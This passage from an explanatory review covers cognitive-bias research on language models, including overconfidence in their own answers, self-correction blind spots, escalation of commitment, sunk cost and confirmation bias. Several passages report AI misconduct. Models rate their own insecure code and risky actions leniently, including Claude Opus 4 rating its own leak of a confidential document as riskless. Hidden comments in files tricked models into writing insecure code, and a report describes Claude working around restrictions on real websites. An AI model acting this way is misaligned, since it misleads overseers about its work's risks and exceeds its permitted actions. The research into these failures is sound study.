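| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured |

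GPT-4o shows most clearly that a model can both hold to its own answer and give way to disagreement. Without any advice, it changed a visible answer in 0.7% of trials and a hidden one in 35.2%. But when an adviser disagreed, it changed a visible answer in 83.8% of trials. The same model could therefore seem stubborn or easily swayed, depending on whether anyone had contradicted it. A small DeepSeek model did not fit the pattern. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when the adviser disagreed, so Kumaran and colleagues did not analyse it further.

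Sycophancy may explain part of the yielding, since training on human feedback can reward a model for deferring to others. But it cannot explain why Gemma yielded less than half as often when its own answer was visible, because the adviser gave the same advice with the same stated accuracy in both cases. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model treats a visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it. This would explain the increase in confidence without assuming that the model feels pride or embarrassment, although they did not test this directly.

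### Confidence in planted answers

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar boost in confidence when they moved an answer from the user's message to the model's. They placed each option from four-option multiple-choice questions in one message or the other and asked how likely it was to be correct. Across six open models, confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's message, depending on how they measured it. Sycophancy should have made the models more confident in the user's answers instead.

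The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, where the gap was 8 to 22 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think models treat having given an answer as evidence that they were confident in it. That would be poor evidence here, because the researchers had made each model appear to give all four answers to the same question. Its confidence in the four should have added up to 100%, but the average total, depending on the measure, was 198% to 315% when the answers were labeled as the model's and 135% to 243% when they were labeled as the user's.

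The role label may not fully explain this gap, because the researchers also worded their request for a percentage differently, referring to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, also questions whether the confidence that models report is an estimate of how likely they are to be right.

### Errors that models correct only for others

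A model that is too confident in its own answers might also overlook its own mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's unfinished reply. For example, the text might say that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui then measured how often the model went on to reach the correct answer, and defined the self-correction blind spot as:

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

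If a model corrected 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own replies, its blind spot would be 65%, because its correction rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left uncorrected.

It is less clear that the models were defending their own work. A model had to interrupt itself mid-message to correct an error in its own reply, but it responded to an error in the user's message by starting a new message, where a correction is natural. Tsui could not vary the role label without also changing whether the model was continuing a message or starting one, and so limits the claims to conversational role rather than authorship.

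The remedies suggest that the models lacked a habit of correcting themselves. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, even though the error was still in the model's own reply. Tsui found very few correction words, such as "wait" or "however", in most of the training sets examined for non-reasoning models. Training one model on 5,306 examples rich in corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which see many corrections in training, had little or no blind spot. A single word should not have made so much difference if the models were strongly committed to their answers because they were their own.

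Planted errors also exaggerate how often the problem arises in practice. Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may not have known enough to catch many of the others.

### When a model reviews its own actions

Developers often ask a coding agent to check its work before they accept it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge their own work leniently. A model rated an action, such as a change to a program. The action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, in the model's own previous message, or in the same message as its rating.

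Models tended to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when it appeared in their own message. In one test, the researchers hid comments in a program's files to trick models into writing insecure code. Models were up to five times as likely to approve the resulting code when it appeared as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

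The leniency was greatest for bad work, where a review matters most. When program changes appeared in a new conversation, the model rated a change that passed its tests above one that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when each change was in the model's previous message, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the change in the same message. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

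Khullar and colleagues also tested the position of the work separately from statements about who wrote it. When insecure code was in the user's message, telling the model that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. Putting the code in the model's own message had a much larger effect, but mainly when that model had actually written it. Placing another model's code there often raised the rating little or not at all.

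So the role label alone was not enough. Models may detect features of their own writing, such as a style or wording to which they assign especially high probability. Developers who test a reviewing model on a fixed set of other models' mistakes could therefore miss the problem and overestimate how well it will catch its own.

### Whether saying "your answer" is enough

Telling models whose position it was had a much larger effect on their answers to the moral dilemmas in *Beyond Sycophancy*. GPT-4o favoured a planted position over its original one in 91% of cases when the prompt attributed the planted position to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 80%, 61% and 49%, in the same order.

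The word "your" accounted for much of this. On a smaller set of dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the planted position in 80.6% of cases when the prompt began "Note that your previous answer was". The rate fell to 13.3% without "your" and to 24.2% without "Note that", so GPT-4o responded strongly only when both were present.

Newer models were much less likely to adopt the position they were given. When the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier answer, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 12% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19%. Crediting the position to GPT-5.4 itself instead of another AI changed its rate by only five percentage points. The result for GPT-5.2's confidence in its own answers suggests that ownership effects have not disappeared, but an experiment on GPT-4o is a poor basis for estimating their size in later models.

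*Beyond Sycophancy* also tested whether a model would keep a planted position after seeing a counterargument. When GPT-4o had adopted the position, it still favoured that position after the counterargument about a quarter of the time, and the rate hardly depended on whom the position was attributed to. The paper compares this persistence to human commitment. However, GPT-4o saw the counterargument in a separate run, which repeated the planted position but included no record that the model had adopted it, so a commitment made in the first run could not have caused the persistence.

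These results do not settle whether a model treats an answer as its own because of the role label or because of an explicit statement. In Kumaran and colleagues' ownership test, the published prompt changes only the user's message, so the answer seems to have stayed under the model's own label. One statement that the answer came from elsewhere apparently removed the bias. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, telling the model that the code was its own had little effect when the code was under the user's label. It may be easier to persuade a model that an answer is not its own than that it is. The kind of question probably matters too, because a model can inspect code for faults but has less to check when the prompt states its earlier view on a moral dilemma.

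### Taking the answer out of view

Hiding who produced an answer is a simple remedy. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the work into a new conversation before asking a model to judge it. Developers may prefer to ask in the same conversation, which is simpler and can be cheaper, but the review is then less reliable. The ZooKeeper agent could pass its diagnosis and the failed test to a fresh copy of the same model without saying who wrote the diagnosis.

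Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest showing the answer as part of the user's message. This made the models' stated confidence more accurate, but three of every four answers in the test were wrong and the models were too confident overall, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have helped. A better remedy would lower confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones, and the researchers found no clear difference in how much it fell for each.

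Hiding a model's earlier answer from it can also make its confidence less accurate when someone disagrees with that answer. With no advice, hiding Gemma's answer reduced its average overconfidence from 0.21 to almost zero. With opposing advice, Gemma was overconfident by 0.09 when it could see its answer and underconfident by 0.30 when it could not. A developer who hides an agent's earlier conclusion to make it less stubborn should also check that it doesn't give in too easily when a reviewer objects.

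## Persisting with a failing course of action

An agent that sticks to a wrong plan can make more errors than a model that sticks to a wrong answer to a single question, because each wasted step can lead to another. Psychologists study two forms of this problem in people. They have different causes, but in both, a person invests more in a failing project.

Escalation of commitment means persisting with a project because one is responsible for starting it. The sunk-cost effect means persisting because of the money or effort that has already been put in, no matter who decided to put it in. A manager who takes over a half-built bridge can show the sunk-cost effect without having started the project, and a manager who chose a bad supplier last week can escalate even if nothing has been spent. If the ZooKeeper agent kept editing the quorum code because the diagnosis was its own, that would be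 escalation. If it kept editing to avoid wasting forty steps of work, that would be the sunk-cost effect, and we would expect it to persist just as long if another agent had taken those steps.

### Responsibility for a bad investment

The psychologist Barry Staw first demonstrated escalation in 1976, with 240 business students who played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Some studied ten years of figures and gave $10 million for research to one of two divisions. They then learned how that division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Others made only the second decision, after reading that someone else had made the first.

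Students whose own choice had failed gave that division about $13.1 million of the $20 million. The other three groups gave the previously funded division between $8.4 million and $9.4 million, so neither failure nor responsibility made much difference on its own. Staw attributed the larger sum to self-justification. Cutting the money would mean admitting a mistake, and a recovery would prove the first decision right.

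Later studies do not consistently support him. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran the condition in which people's own choice had failed and observed no escalation. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates and found that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation, but that escalation can occur without them. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page in an online record of replications, lists a failed replication by Białek and colleagues in 2021. As with free choice in the dissonance experiments, a model that reproduced the famous result would not necessarily be behaving as people do.

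### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. The trips were on the same weekend, and neither ticket could be sold or returned. Thirty-three students chose Michigan, although the money was already spent and the only remaining difference was that they would enjoy Michigan less.

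Arkes and Blumer then tested the effect with real money. They sold season tickets to a university theatre at the full price of $15 or at a discounted price of $13 or $8, assigned at random, and counted the tickets that 54 buyers used. Over the first five plays, buyers who had paid $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ reliably.

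This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The early difference was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 discount, although people who got the larger discount had spent much less on their tickets. People may have expected less of plays sold at a discount.

The largest effect came from a story about an airline company developing a plane that radar cannot detect. A rival has just started selling one that is faster and cheaper to run. When the company had already completed 90% of a $10 million project, 41 of 48 students chose to spend the last 10%. When an employee proposed starting such a project with the company's last $1 million, only 10 of 60 agreed. In another pair of groups, students who read that the money had been spent put the plane's chance of success at 41%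 on average, compared with 34% in the other group. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism caused people to continue or resulted from their decision to do so.

### Why people continue, and when they should

Self-justification explains why responsibility might matter, but the skiers had no failing decision to defend to anyone. Arkes and Blumer thought that people persist mainly because they don't want to appear wasteful. Stopping means admitting that the earlier money was wasted, and people can put off that admission by paying more.

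Another explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In this theory, people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains (loss aversion), and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. The economist Richard Thaler applied it to two friends, one with a free ticket and one who paid for his, deciding whether to go to a football game in a blizzard.

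Suppose that losing x dollars feels like −√x, and that sitting through the blizzard is as bad as losing $25, or −5. If the game is worth +5, the friend with the free ticket is indifferent between going and staying home. The other friend paid $11 for his ticket. If he stays home, he feels that loss as −√11, or about −3.3. If he goes, the ticket and the blizzard together feel like losing $36, or −6, and the game raises the total to −1. He goes because −1 is better than −3.3. This result depends on him still counting the $11 as a loss when he decides. If he had written it off, he would be as indifferent as his friend. Prospect theory also holds that people particularly dislike certain losses, and quitting makes a loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance of avoiding it.

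Of these explanations, self-justification would require a language model to treat the first decision as its own and to have a reason to defend it. Aversion to waste and the valuation of losses require only a record of what has been spent, so they could also affect an agent that inherited the record from someone else.

Continuing is often the right decision. The test is whether

chance of success × value of success − remaining cost

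is greater than what the best alternative would bring. Past spending does not appear in this formula, but it can lower the remaining cost. If a company has spent $9 million on a plane, needs another $1 million to finish it and expects $1.5 million in sales, it should finish. It will lose $8.5 million overall, but it would lose $9 million by stopping.

Some of the difference in the radar-plane experiment may also reflect good sense, because neither of its comparisons holds both the product and the remaining cost constant. Students with a project under way could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while those starting afresh were offered a $1 million plane for $1 million. Arkes and Blumer noticed that the cheaper plane might seem inferior, so they ran a version in which the new project cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students agreed to fund it. But that project required ten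 times as much further spending as finishing the plane already under way. The ski trips are a cleaner test, because neither ticket required any further payment.

An agent's past work can likewise reduce the work that remains. After thirty steps on one part of a program, the agent may know how that part works, so another attempt there would take less effort than an attempt elsewhere. Persistence becomes a bias only when the agent gives past work more weight than this saved effort justifies.

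### Staw's task with a language model

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini. In half of 2,000 trials the model made both decisions, and in the other half it played a new executive who inherited the first decision. The table gives the average amount, in millions of dollars out of 20, that the model gave to the division funded first.

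| First decision | Division's results | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Bad | 13.1 | 4.65 |
| Inherited | Bad | 9.4 | 5.18 |
| Own | Good | 9.2 | 14.41 |
| Inherited | Good | 8.4 | 14.19 |

o4-mini gave slightly less money to a failing division it had chosen itself than to one someone else had chosen, the reverse of Staw's result. The bigger contrast is that Staw's students gave more to a division that had done badly, while o4-mini gave a division that had done well about three times as much as one that had done badly.

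The $0.53 million difference between owned and inherited failures may have little to do with ownership. When the model had made the first decision, the prompt added that senior management was watching and that the model's job depended on sound judgement. The inherited version had no such warning, so scrutiny may have made the model more careful. The two versions may also have differed in which division was failing, because the model picked the first division in one version and it was picked at random in the other.

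The model's choices may also reflect descriptions of the experiment in its training data. Barkett and colleagues kept the original budgets and the dates 1967 and 1972, and Staw's experiment is a standard example in textbooks on decision-making. A model trained on those textbooks could give the answer they recommend, yet be more likely to persist with a failing plan that looked less familiar.

An earlier test found a weak bias in the same direction as in humans. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* described a past decision to 20 models, along with evidence that it should have been different, and asked how strongly they intended to change it, from 0% to 100%. One version attributed the decision to the model and the other to someone else. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 the strongest possible, GPT-4o scored 0.12. That score would correspond, for example, to a 50%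 intention to change someone else's decision and about a 44% intention to change its own. Escalation was one of the weaker of the 30 biases tested.

In a second experiment, Barkett and colleagues had o4-mini advise a vice-president who had made the first investment. In 500 trials, it never endorsed a plan to put more money into a failing division. But its answers are hard to interpret as consistently good judgement, because it backed moving money away from a failing division in only 12.6% of cases and away from a recovering one in 85.8%.

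### Two models deciding together

The results changed sharply when two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing the money. In all 500 trials, the models were responsible for a failing investment. Barkett and colleagues counted 46.2% of the decisions as escalation when one copy played a vice-president and the other an assistant who could only advise. When the two were peers who had to decide jointly, the figure was 99.2% (249 of 251).

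Two peer agents might settle on whatever either of them proposes first, because models tend to agree with the other speaker. If so, adding a second agent to catch mistakes could make a failing plan harder to abandon. This would be sycophancy rather than commitment, and it could happen even if neither model treated the first investment as its own.

The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it. Barkett and colleagues do not explain what split of the money counted as escalation. They report the same two figures, 0.462 with a vice-president and 0.992 with peers, both as escalation rates and as the average share of the money that went to Consumer Products. Those averages imply an overall share of about 0.73, but the published overall share is 0.487, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. If they scored escalation by the share going to Consumer Products, the peers may have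 been agreeing on a favourite division instead of defending a failed one.

### An executive with a stake in the failing division

In their last experiment, Barkett and colleagues asked o4-mini to play a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while a rival division was gaining. The vice-president had stock options that depended on the failing division, was going through a divorce, was paying for a child's college education, and risked losing job and reputation. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the failing division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and it gave at least 60% in 97.45% of trials.

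Barkett and colleagues treat this as strong escalation, but the character has an ordinary financial reason to support the division. Someone whose options lose value when a division fails may want to fund it even if a predecessor chose it. This conflict of interest is bad for the company, but it need not involve any error about past spending. The prompt also described the character as a leader confronting sunk costs and concerned about a legacy. That made the expected storyline nearly explicit, and a model that portrayed the executive as stubborn would be playing the role well.

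The experiment has no comparison that could separate these possibilities. Barkett and colleagues tested the average allocation against an even split, but an unbiased answer need not be 50%. A better test would change one fact in the biography at a time. If the model moved the money to the rival division when the character's options depended on that division, it would be acting out the character's interests. If it still favored the division the character had championed, but gave that division less when a predecessor had championed it instead, the result would look much more like escalation.

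The present evidence therefore fits a model faithfully playing its assigned role better than a model with a bias of its own. This still matters to developers who give an agent a detailed professional identity, because an agent playing a character with something to lose may make that character's decisions with real money, even if the model would have decided differently without the role.

### Ten steps down a dead end

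Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured what agents do when their own record shows them on the wrong track, rather than asking them what someone in an investment story should do. They built 200 small fictional worlds, each with at most a few dozen documents of about 17 words. An agent could search a world by keyword, which returned up to three titles with snippets, or open a document in full. It could take up to 12 of these actions before it had to answer.

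One question is which organisation the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer: the curator came from a particular delegation, Dagny Hollman led that delegation, she left to start a new organisation, and that organisation was Cobalt Laboratories. Another set of documents leads from the event's organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and a company named Meridian Analytics, which are irrelevant to the answer.

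Xiao and Yu compared three starting points. Some agents began with only the question. Others began with a prefilled history of ten searches along the false trail, written as if the agents had made them. A third group began with ten prefilled searches for unrelated documents in the same world, with the same number of results and nearly the same length. An agent counted as having switched if at least one of its new searches returned mostly documents from the correct route.

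The neutral history is needed because a long context can make a model less effective whatever it contains. Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, switched in 100% of worlds with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. The total drop of 76.5 points therefore splits into two parts:

100 − 87 = 13 points from having any history of that length

87 − 23.5 = 63.5 points from the dead-end content

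Every model switched in all worlds when it had no history. The table shows the switching rates with each history. It also shows how much switching changed in a separate test when the prompt credited the earlier work to another assistant.

| Model | Neutral history (%) | Dead-end history (%) | Change when credited to another (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0 | 23.5 | −8.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 82.6 | −3.0 |
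| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 92.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 93.3 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 96.4 | +2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100 | 100 | −0.5 |

Qwen3-Next is clearly an exception. In the eight other models, length alone had no effect. The dead-end content caused drops of 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven of them and no drop in MiniMax M2.5.

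Xiao and Yu call this a sunk-cost test, but the dead-end history differs from the neutral one in more than wasted effort. It contains names to follow up, such as Ilsa Kalvane, while the neutral history deliberately contains no leads. The final instruction is also to continue "from where you left off", which after a dead-end history is close to a request to keep pursuing the same lead. An agent could do so because the lead looks promising and the user seems to want it followed, without giving any weight to the ten steps already taken.

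Shorter histories help to separate the effect of past effort from that of a misleading lead. If past effort were the cause, ten wasted steps should make an agent much less likely to switch than two. Qwen3-Next already showed a large drop after two steps, which fits a misleading lead better than a growing investment. The measure also cannot distinguish an agent that keeps following the misleading lead from one that stops and answers too soon, since neither makes the search that counts as a switch.

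### Whose dead end it was

For the ownership test, Xiao and Yu replaced the prefilled searches with a written summary of the same steps, placed before the question. They introduced the summary in one version as "the work you have done so far" and in the other as notes from a previous assistant that had worked on the question.

None of the ten models (the nine in the table and Claude Fable 5) showed a detectable effect. For eight of them, the results were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five points in either direction. Qwen3-Next switched eight points less often when the work belonged to someone else, which is the opposite of what escalation predicts, but that difference could be due to chance.

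This is good evidence against a large effect from telling a model whose work it was, but it doesn't test other kinds of ownership. The summary was in the user's message in both versions, so the role label never changed. In Khullar and colleagues' code reviews, putting a model's work in its own message affected it far more than stating who wrote the work. Having run the searches itself might likewise keep an agent on the same course, even though being told that it ran them does not. Most models may also have had little room to show a difference, if they switched as often here as they did with the prefilled searches.

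Prefilled histories have a related weakness, because the agent did not choose those searches and the record includes none of the reasoning that would have led to them. In people, choosing the course of action is supposed to create the commitment. Some models may also treat an invented history as suspicious. Claude Fable 5's safety layer blocked fabricated tool histories, so Xiao and Yu could not run the main test on that model.

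They therefore tried a version in which agents did the work themselves. The search tool steered each agent's first five searches towards the dead end and then worked normally. Many agents answered before they reached a normal search, which makes the results hard to interpret. Only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 runs reached one, but 24 of those switched. Claude Opus 5 reached one in 199 of 200 runs and switched in 85.4% of them, almost exactly its rate with the prefilled history.

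Opus 5's figures show no sign that it stuck to real work more firmly than to invented work, although the two versions differed in length and in the number of actions left. Qwen3-Next's figures are less informative, because an agent still searching after five poor results probably already doubts its answer. The runs that ended early may be the more important failure, because an agent that accepts a false trail and stops still gives its user a wrong answer, even though it hasn't put more effort into a failing course.

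### Staying with a goal

Other experiments let agents choose their own goals and measure how long they keep them. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, adapted a fishing game in which players fill nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. Each turn offers a different number of each animal. Taking the same animal again adds to the net, while switching animals empties it. Because the offers sometimes change suddenly, abandoning a half-full net can be the better choice.

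Molinaro and colleagues calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. This value would be 0 for an optimal player, because the calculation already accounts for the animals lost by switching. A positive value means the player stayed too long.

| Player | Switching point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
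| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did, and GPT-5 persisted more. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice of animal in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each, so Molinaro and colleagues could not calculate a switching point for it.

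Similar scores did not always mean similar play. Qwen3 32B filled fewer nets than people because it was worse at choosing a new animal when it switched. Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled people on all the measures, but it may have learned from the human data, which had been public.

Another game in the same study suggests that Claude's persistence had little to do with a half-full net. On each turn, players chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Switching potions after a failed attempt wasted nothing, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, compared with 54% for people. Only 7% of its attempts succeeded. No potion had more than 24 possible recipes, and there were 144 turns, so a player who tried each recipe once would have solved one quickly. Claude must often have been repeating recipes that had already failed. Copying its previous move is a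 simpler explanation than loyalty to an investment, and it could also explain agents that keep repeating a tool call after an error.

### Persistence that training rewards

An agent may also keep going because post-training rewarded it for finishing tasks. If a coding agent is rewarded when the tests pass but not when it reports that it is stuck, training will favour trying again. Such an agent could persist without overvaluing its earlier work.

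A person who escalates keeps a failing plan because they have to defend it. An agent trained to finish tasks has a reason to keep only the goal, so it may drop one plan after another until something works, and it risks trying a method it should not use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

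Working around an obstacle is nearly the opposite of Staw's result, since it involves changing course. Rewards for completion are a plausible cause, but the agent could also be reading an instruction too broadly. One could test the reward explanation by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and rewarding only one for stopping when it cannot properly continue. If rewards are the cause, that copy should stop more often, and whether the agent or someone else began the task should make no difference.

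### Giving the decision to someone else

If people escalate because they are defending their own choices, an organisation could reduce escalation by letting someone else decide whether a project continues. A bank might move a failing loan from the officer who approved it to a colleague. Staw's figures suggest this would help, since students who had inherited a failing investment gave it $3.7 million less than those who had chosen it. The evidence since then is less clear. A 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt examined whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and FORRT records it as a mixed replication.

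The ownership results give little reason to expect the same remedy to work for language-model agents. Telling an agent that its dead-end notes came from another assistant did not make it switch more often, and o4-mini gave slightly more money to an inherited failure than to its own. Passing the whole history to a different model may not help either, since *New Model, Old Habits* found that a model's performance shifted towards that of the model whose history it inherited.

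Changing the record looks more promising. Every model in Xiao and Yu's main test found the correct route when it began with only the question. The developer of the ZooKeeper agent could start a new session with the bug report and the failed test, but not the searches of the quorum folder. But the new agent might go straight back to that folder, as agents tend to do with this bug. A one-line note that the quorum code has been changed and the test still fails would warn it off, though it would also put the word "quorum" back into the context. Nobody has yet tested whether such a short warning helps agents avoid a dead end or leads them back to it.

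## Seeking and reading evidence in favour of a first guess

An agent that starts again with a clean history can still return to the same wrong diagnosis if it looks for evidence only in the places that diagnosis suggests. This is confirmation bias, a term that *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) applies to expectations and working hypotheses as well as settled beliefs. A passing guess can be enough to cause it, even without any earlier spending or public decision.

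Nickerson reviews studies of search, interpretation and memory. In experiments on search, people asked to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert tended to ask questions that an extrovert would answer yes to. In a 1983 experiment on interpretation, Darley and Gross showed two groups the same video of a child taking a school test. Viewers who believed she came from a high socioeconomic background rated her above her grade level, while those who believed she came from a low one rated her below it. Deanna Kuhn found that people remembered evidence as fitting their theories better than it had. Results on memory can be ambiguous, though. Someone who recalls more arguments for one side may hold that view because those arguments come to mind more easily.

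An agent could show something like biased memory if it left evidence against its diagnosis out of its notes, but tests on language models have mostly examined how they search for and interpret evidence.

Confirmation bias overlaps with motivated reasoning, in which people reach a conclusion because they want it to be true. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that such people favour the ways of thinking most likely to produce the conclusion they want, but are limited by their ability to find justifications that seem reasonable. People also test hypotheses one-sidedly when they have no stake in the answer, as Nickerson points out, so a language model could share confirmation bias without wanting anything.

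### Guessing the rule behind 2, 4, 6

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test of biased search in 1960. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three. After each proposal he told them whether it fitted. The rule was simply "numbers in increasing order", which is much broader than the rules most people think of first. A game might go like this:

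| Player's guess | Numbers tested | Fit the guess? | Fit the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going up by two | 6, 8, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Going up by two | 1, 3, 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Going up by two | 20, 22, 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Going up by two | 2, 4, 7 | No | Yes |
| Increasing order | 9, 5, 1 | No | No |

After the third test, many players would feel sure enough to announce "going up by two", and they would be wrong. The numbers 20, 22, 24 would get a yes under either "going up by two" or "increasing order", so by Bayes' rule the answer could not change the odds between the two rules. Testing 2, 4, 7 distinguishes them, because it gets a yes only under "increasing order".

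Some of the tests that fitted the guess were still useful. The numbers 1, 3, 5 rule out "consecutive even numbers", and a player might have chosen them for that reason. N. E. Wetherick objected in 1962 that nobody can tell whether a player is trying to eliminate a hypothesis without knowing which hypotheses the player has in mind. Wason replied with further analyses and experiments, in which some people showed that they understood how to disprove a guess but many did not.

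Six of the 29 players got the rule right with their first announcement, and 21 found it eventually. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the ratio of tests that did not fit the player's current guess to tests that did. This ratio averaged 1.79 among players whose first announcement was right and 0.24 among the others.

### When it makes sense to test what fits

Wason chose a rule that would mislead anyone who tested only cases that fitted their guess. Klayman and Ha (1987) called this habit the positive test strategy and argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that it often works well outside Wason's task.

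Their example is a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product. If every kind of visual advertising would work, the manufacturer will never discover the mistake by running more television commercials, because they will all succeed. This is Wason's trap, in which the guess is narrower than the truth. But if only prime-time commercials work, the guess is too broad, and the manufacturer can discover this only by running more television commercials and seeing some fail. Trying radio or newspapers wouldn't help, since they would fail as expected.

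Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is more likely to expose a mistake when nobody knows how the guess and the truth overlap. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and that a doctor's hypothesis also picks out 100 patients, 60 of whom have it. If the doctor examines a patient who fits the hypothesis, the chance of finding an error is 40 in 100, or 40%. Among the 900 patients who don't fit, 40 have the disease, so the chance is only about 4.4%. When the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the truth, the general relationship is:

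chance that a fitting case exposes an error ÷ chance that a non-fitting case does = (1 − p) ÷ p

where p is the proportion of all cases that have the property. With p = 0.1, the ratio is 9. Positive tests are therefore the better choice when the property is rare and the hypothesis is about the right size. In Wason's task the property is fairly rare, since about one set of three numbers in six is in increasing order, but "going up by two" covers far fewer sets than that.

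Faulty files are also rare, so the ZooKeeper agent can reasonably start in the folder its diagnosis suggests. Its next step should be a test that could prove the diagnosis wrong, such as rerunning the failing test after a repair. Finding more quorum code in the quorum folder could not prove it wrong.

### Hidden rules for language models

Jhaveri and colleagues turned Wason's task into a game for language models. A model sees three whole numbers and guesses the rule they follow. It then proposes three more numbers, learns whether they fit the rule and guesses again, for up to 45 rounds. One game might start with 79, 43, 31, which fit four rules: all the numbers are prime, none is larger than the one before it, all are positive, and at least one is prime. If a model guesses "all prime" when the real rule is "at least one prime", any further set of primes it proposes will fit the real rule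 too. Most of the rules were broad in this way, so tests that fitted the model's guess were often uninformative.

Jhaveri and colleagues ran 80 games for each of 11 set-ups: eight models, three of them tested both with and without written reasoning before each reply. They also tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, they told the model to pick a property of its last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. In Dual-Goal, they told it to find two rules, one for sets called DAX and one for all the others, called MED. When Ryan Tweney and colleagues used the DAX and MED labels with people in 1980, the players tested even fewer sets that broke their guess but found the rule much more often. A set that tested their guess about MED could also reveal a mistake about DAX.

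Each cell gives the percentage of games solved, then the ratio of tests that broke the current guess to tests that fitted it.

| Model | No remedy | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With written reasoning** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 / 0.66 | 78 / 0.75 | 78 / 0.77 |
| QwQ-32B | 50 / 0.36 | 59 / 0.37 | 58 / 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41 / 0.14 | 61 / 0.54 | 60 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35 / 0.32 | 46 / 0.48 | 50 / 0.61 |
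| Qwen3-14B | 34 / 0.19 | 48 / 0.26 | 58 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 / 0.15 | 36 / 0.35 | 40 / 0.55 |
| **Without written reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 / 0.50 | 36 / 0.63 | 10 / 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 / 0.72 | 29 / 0.90 | 13 / 0.41 |
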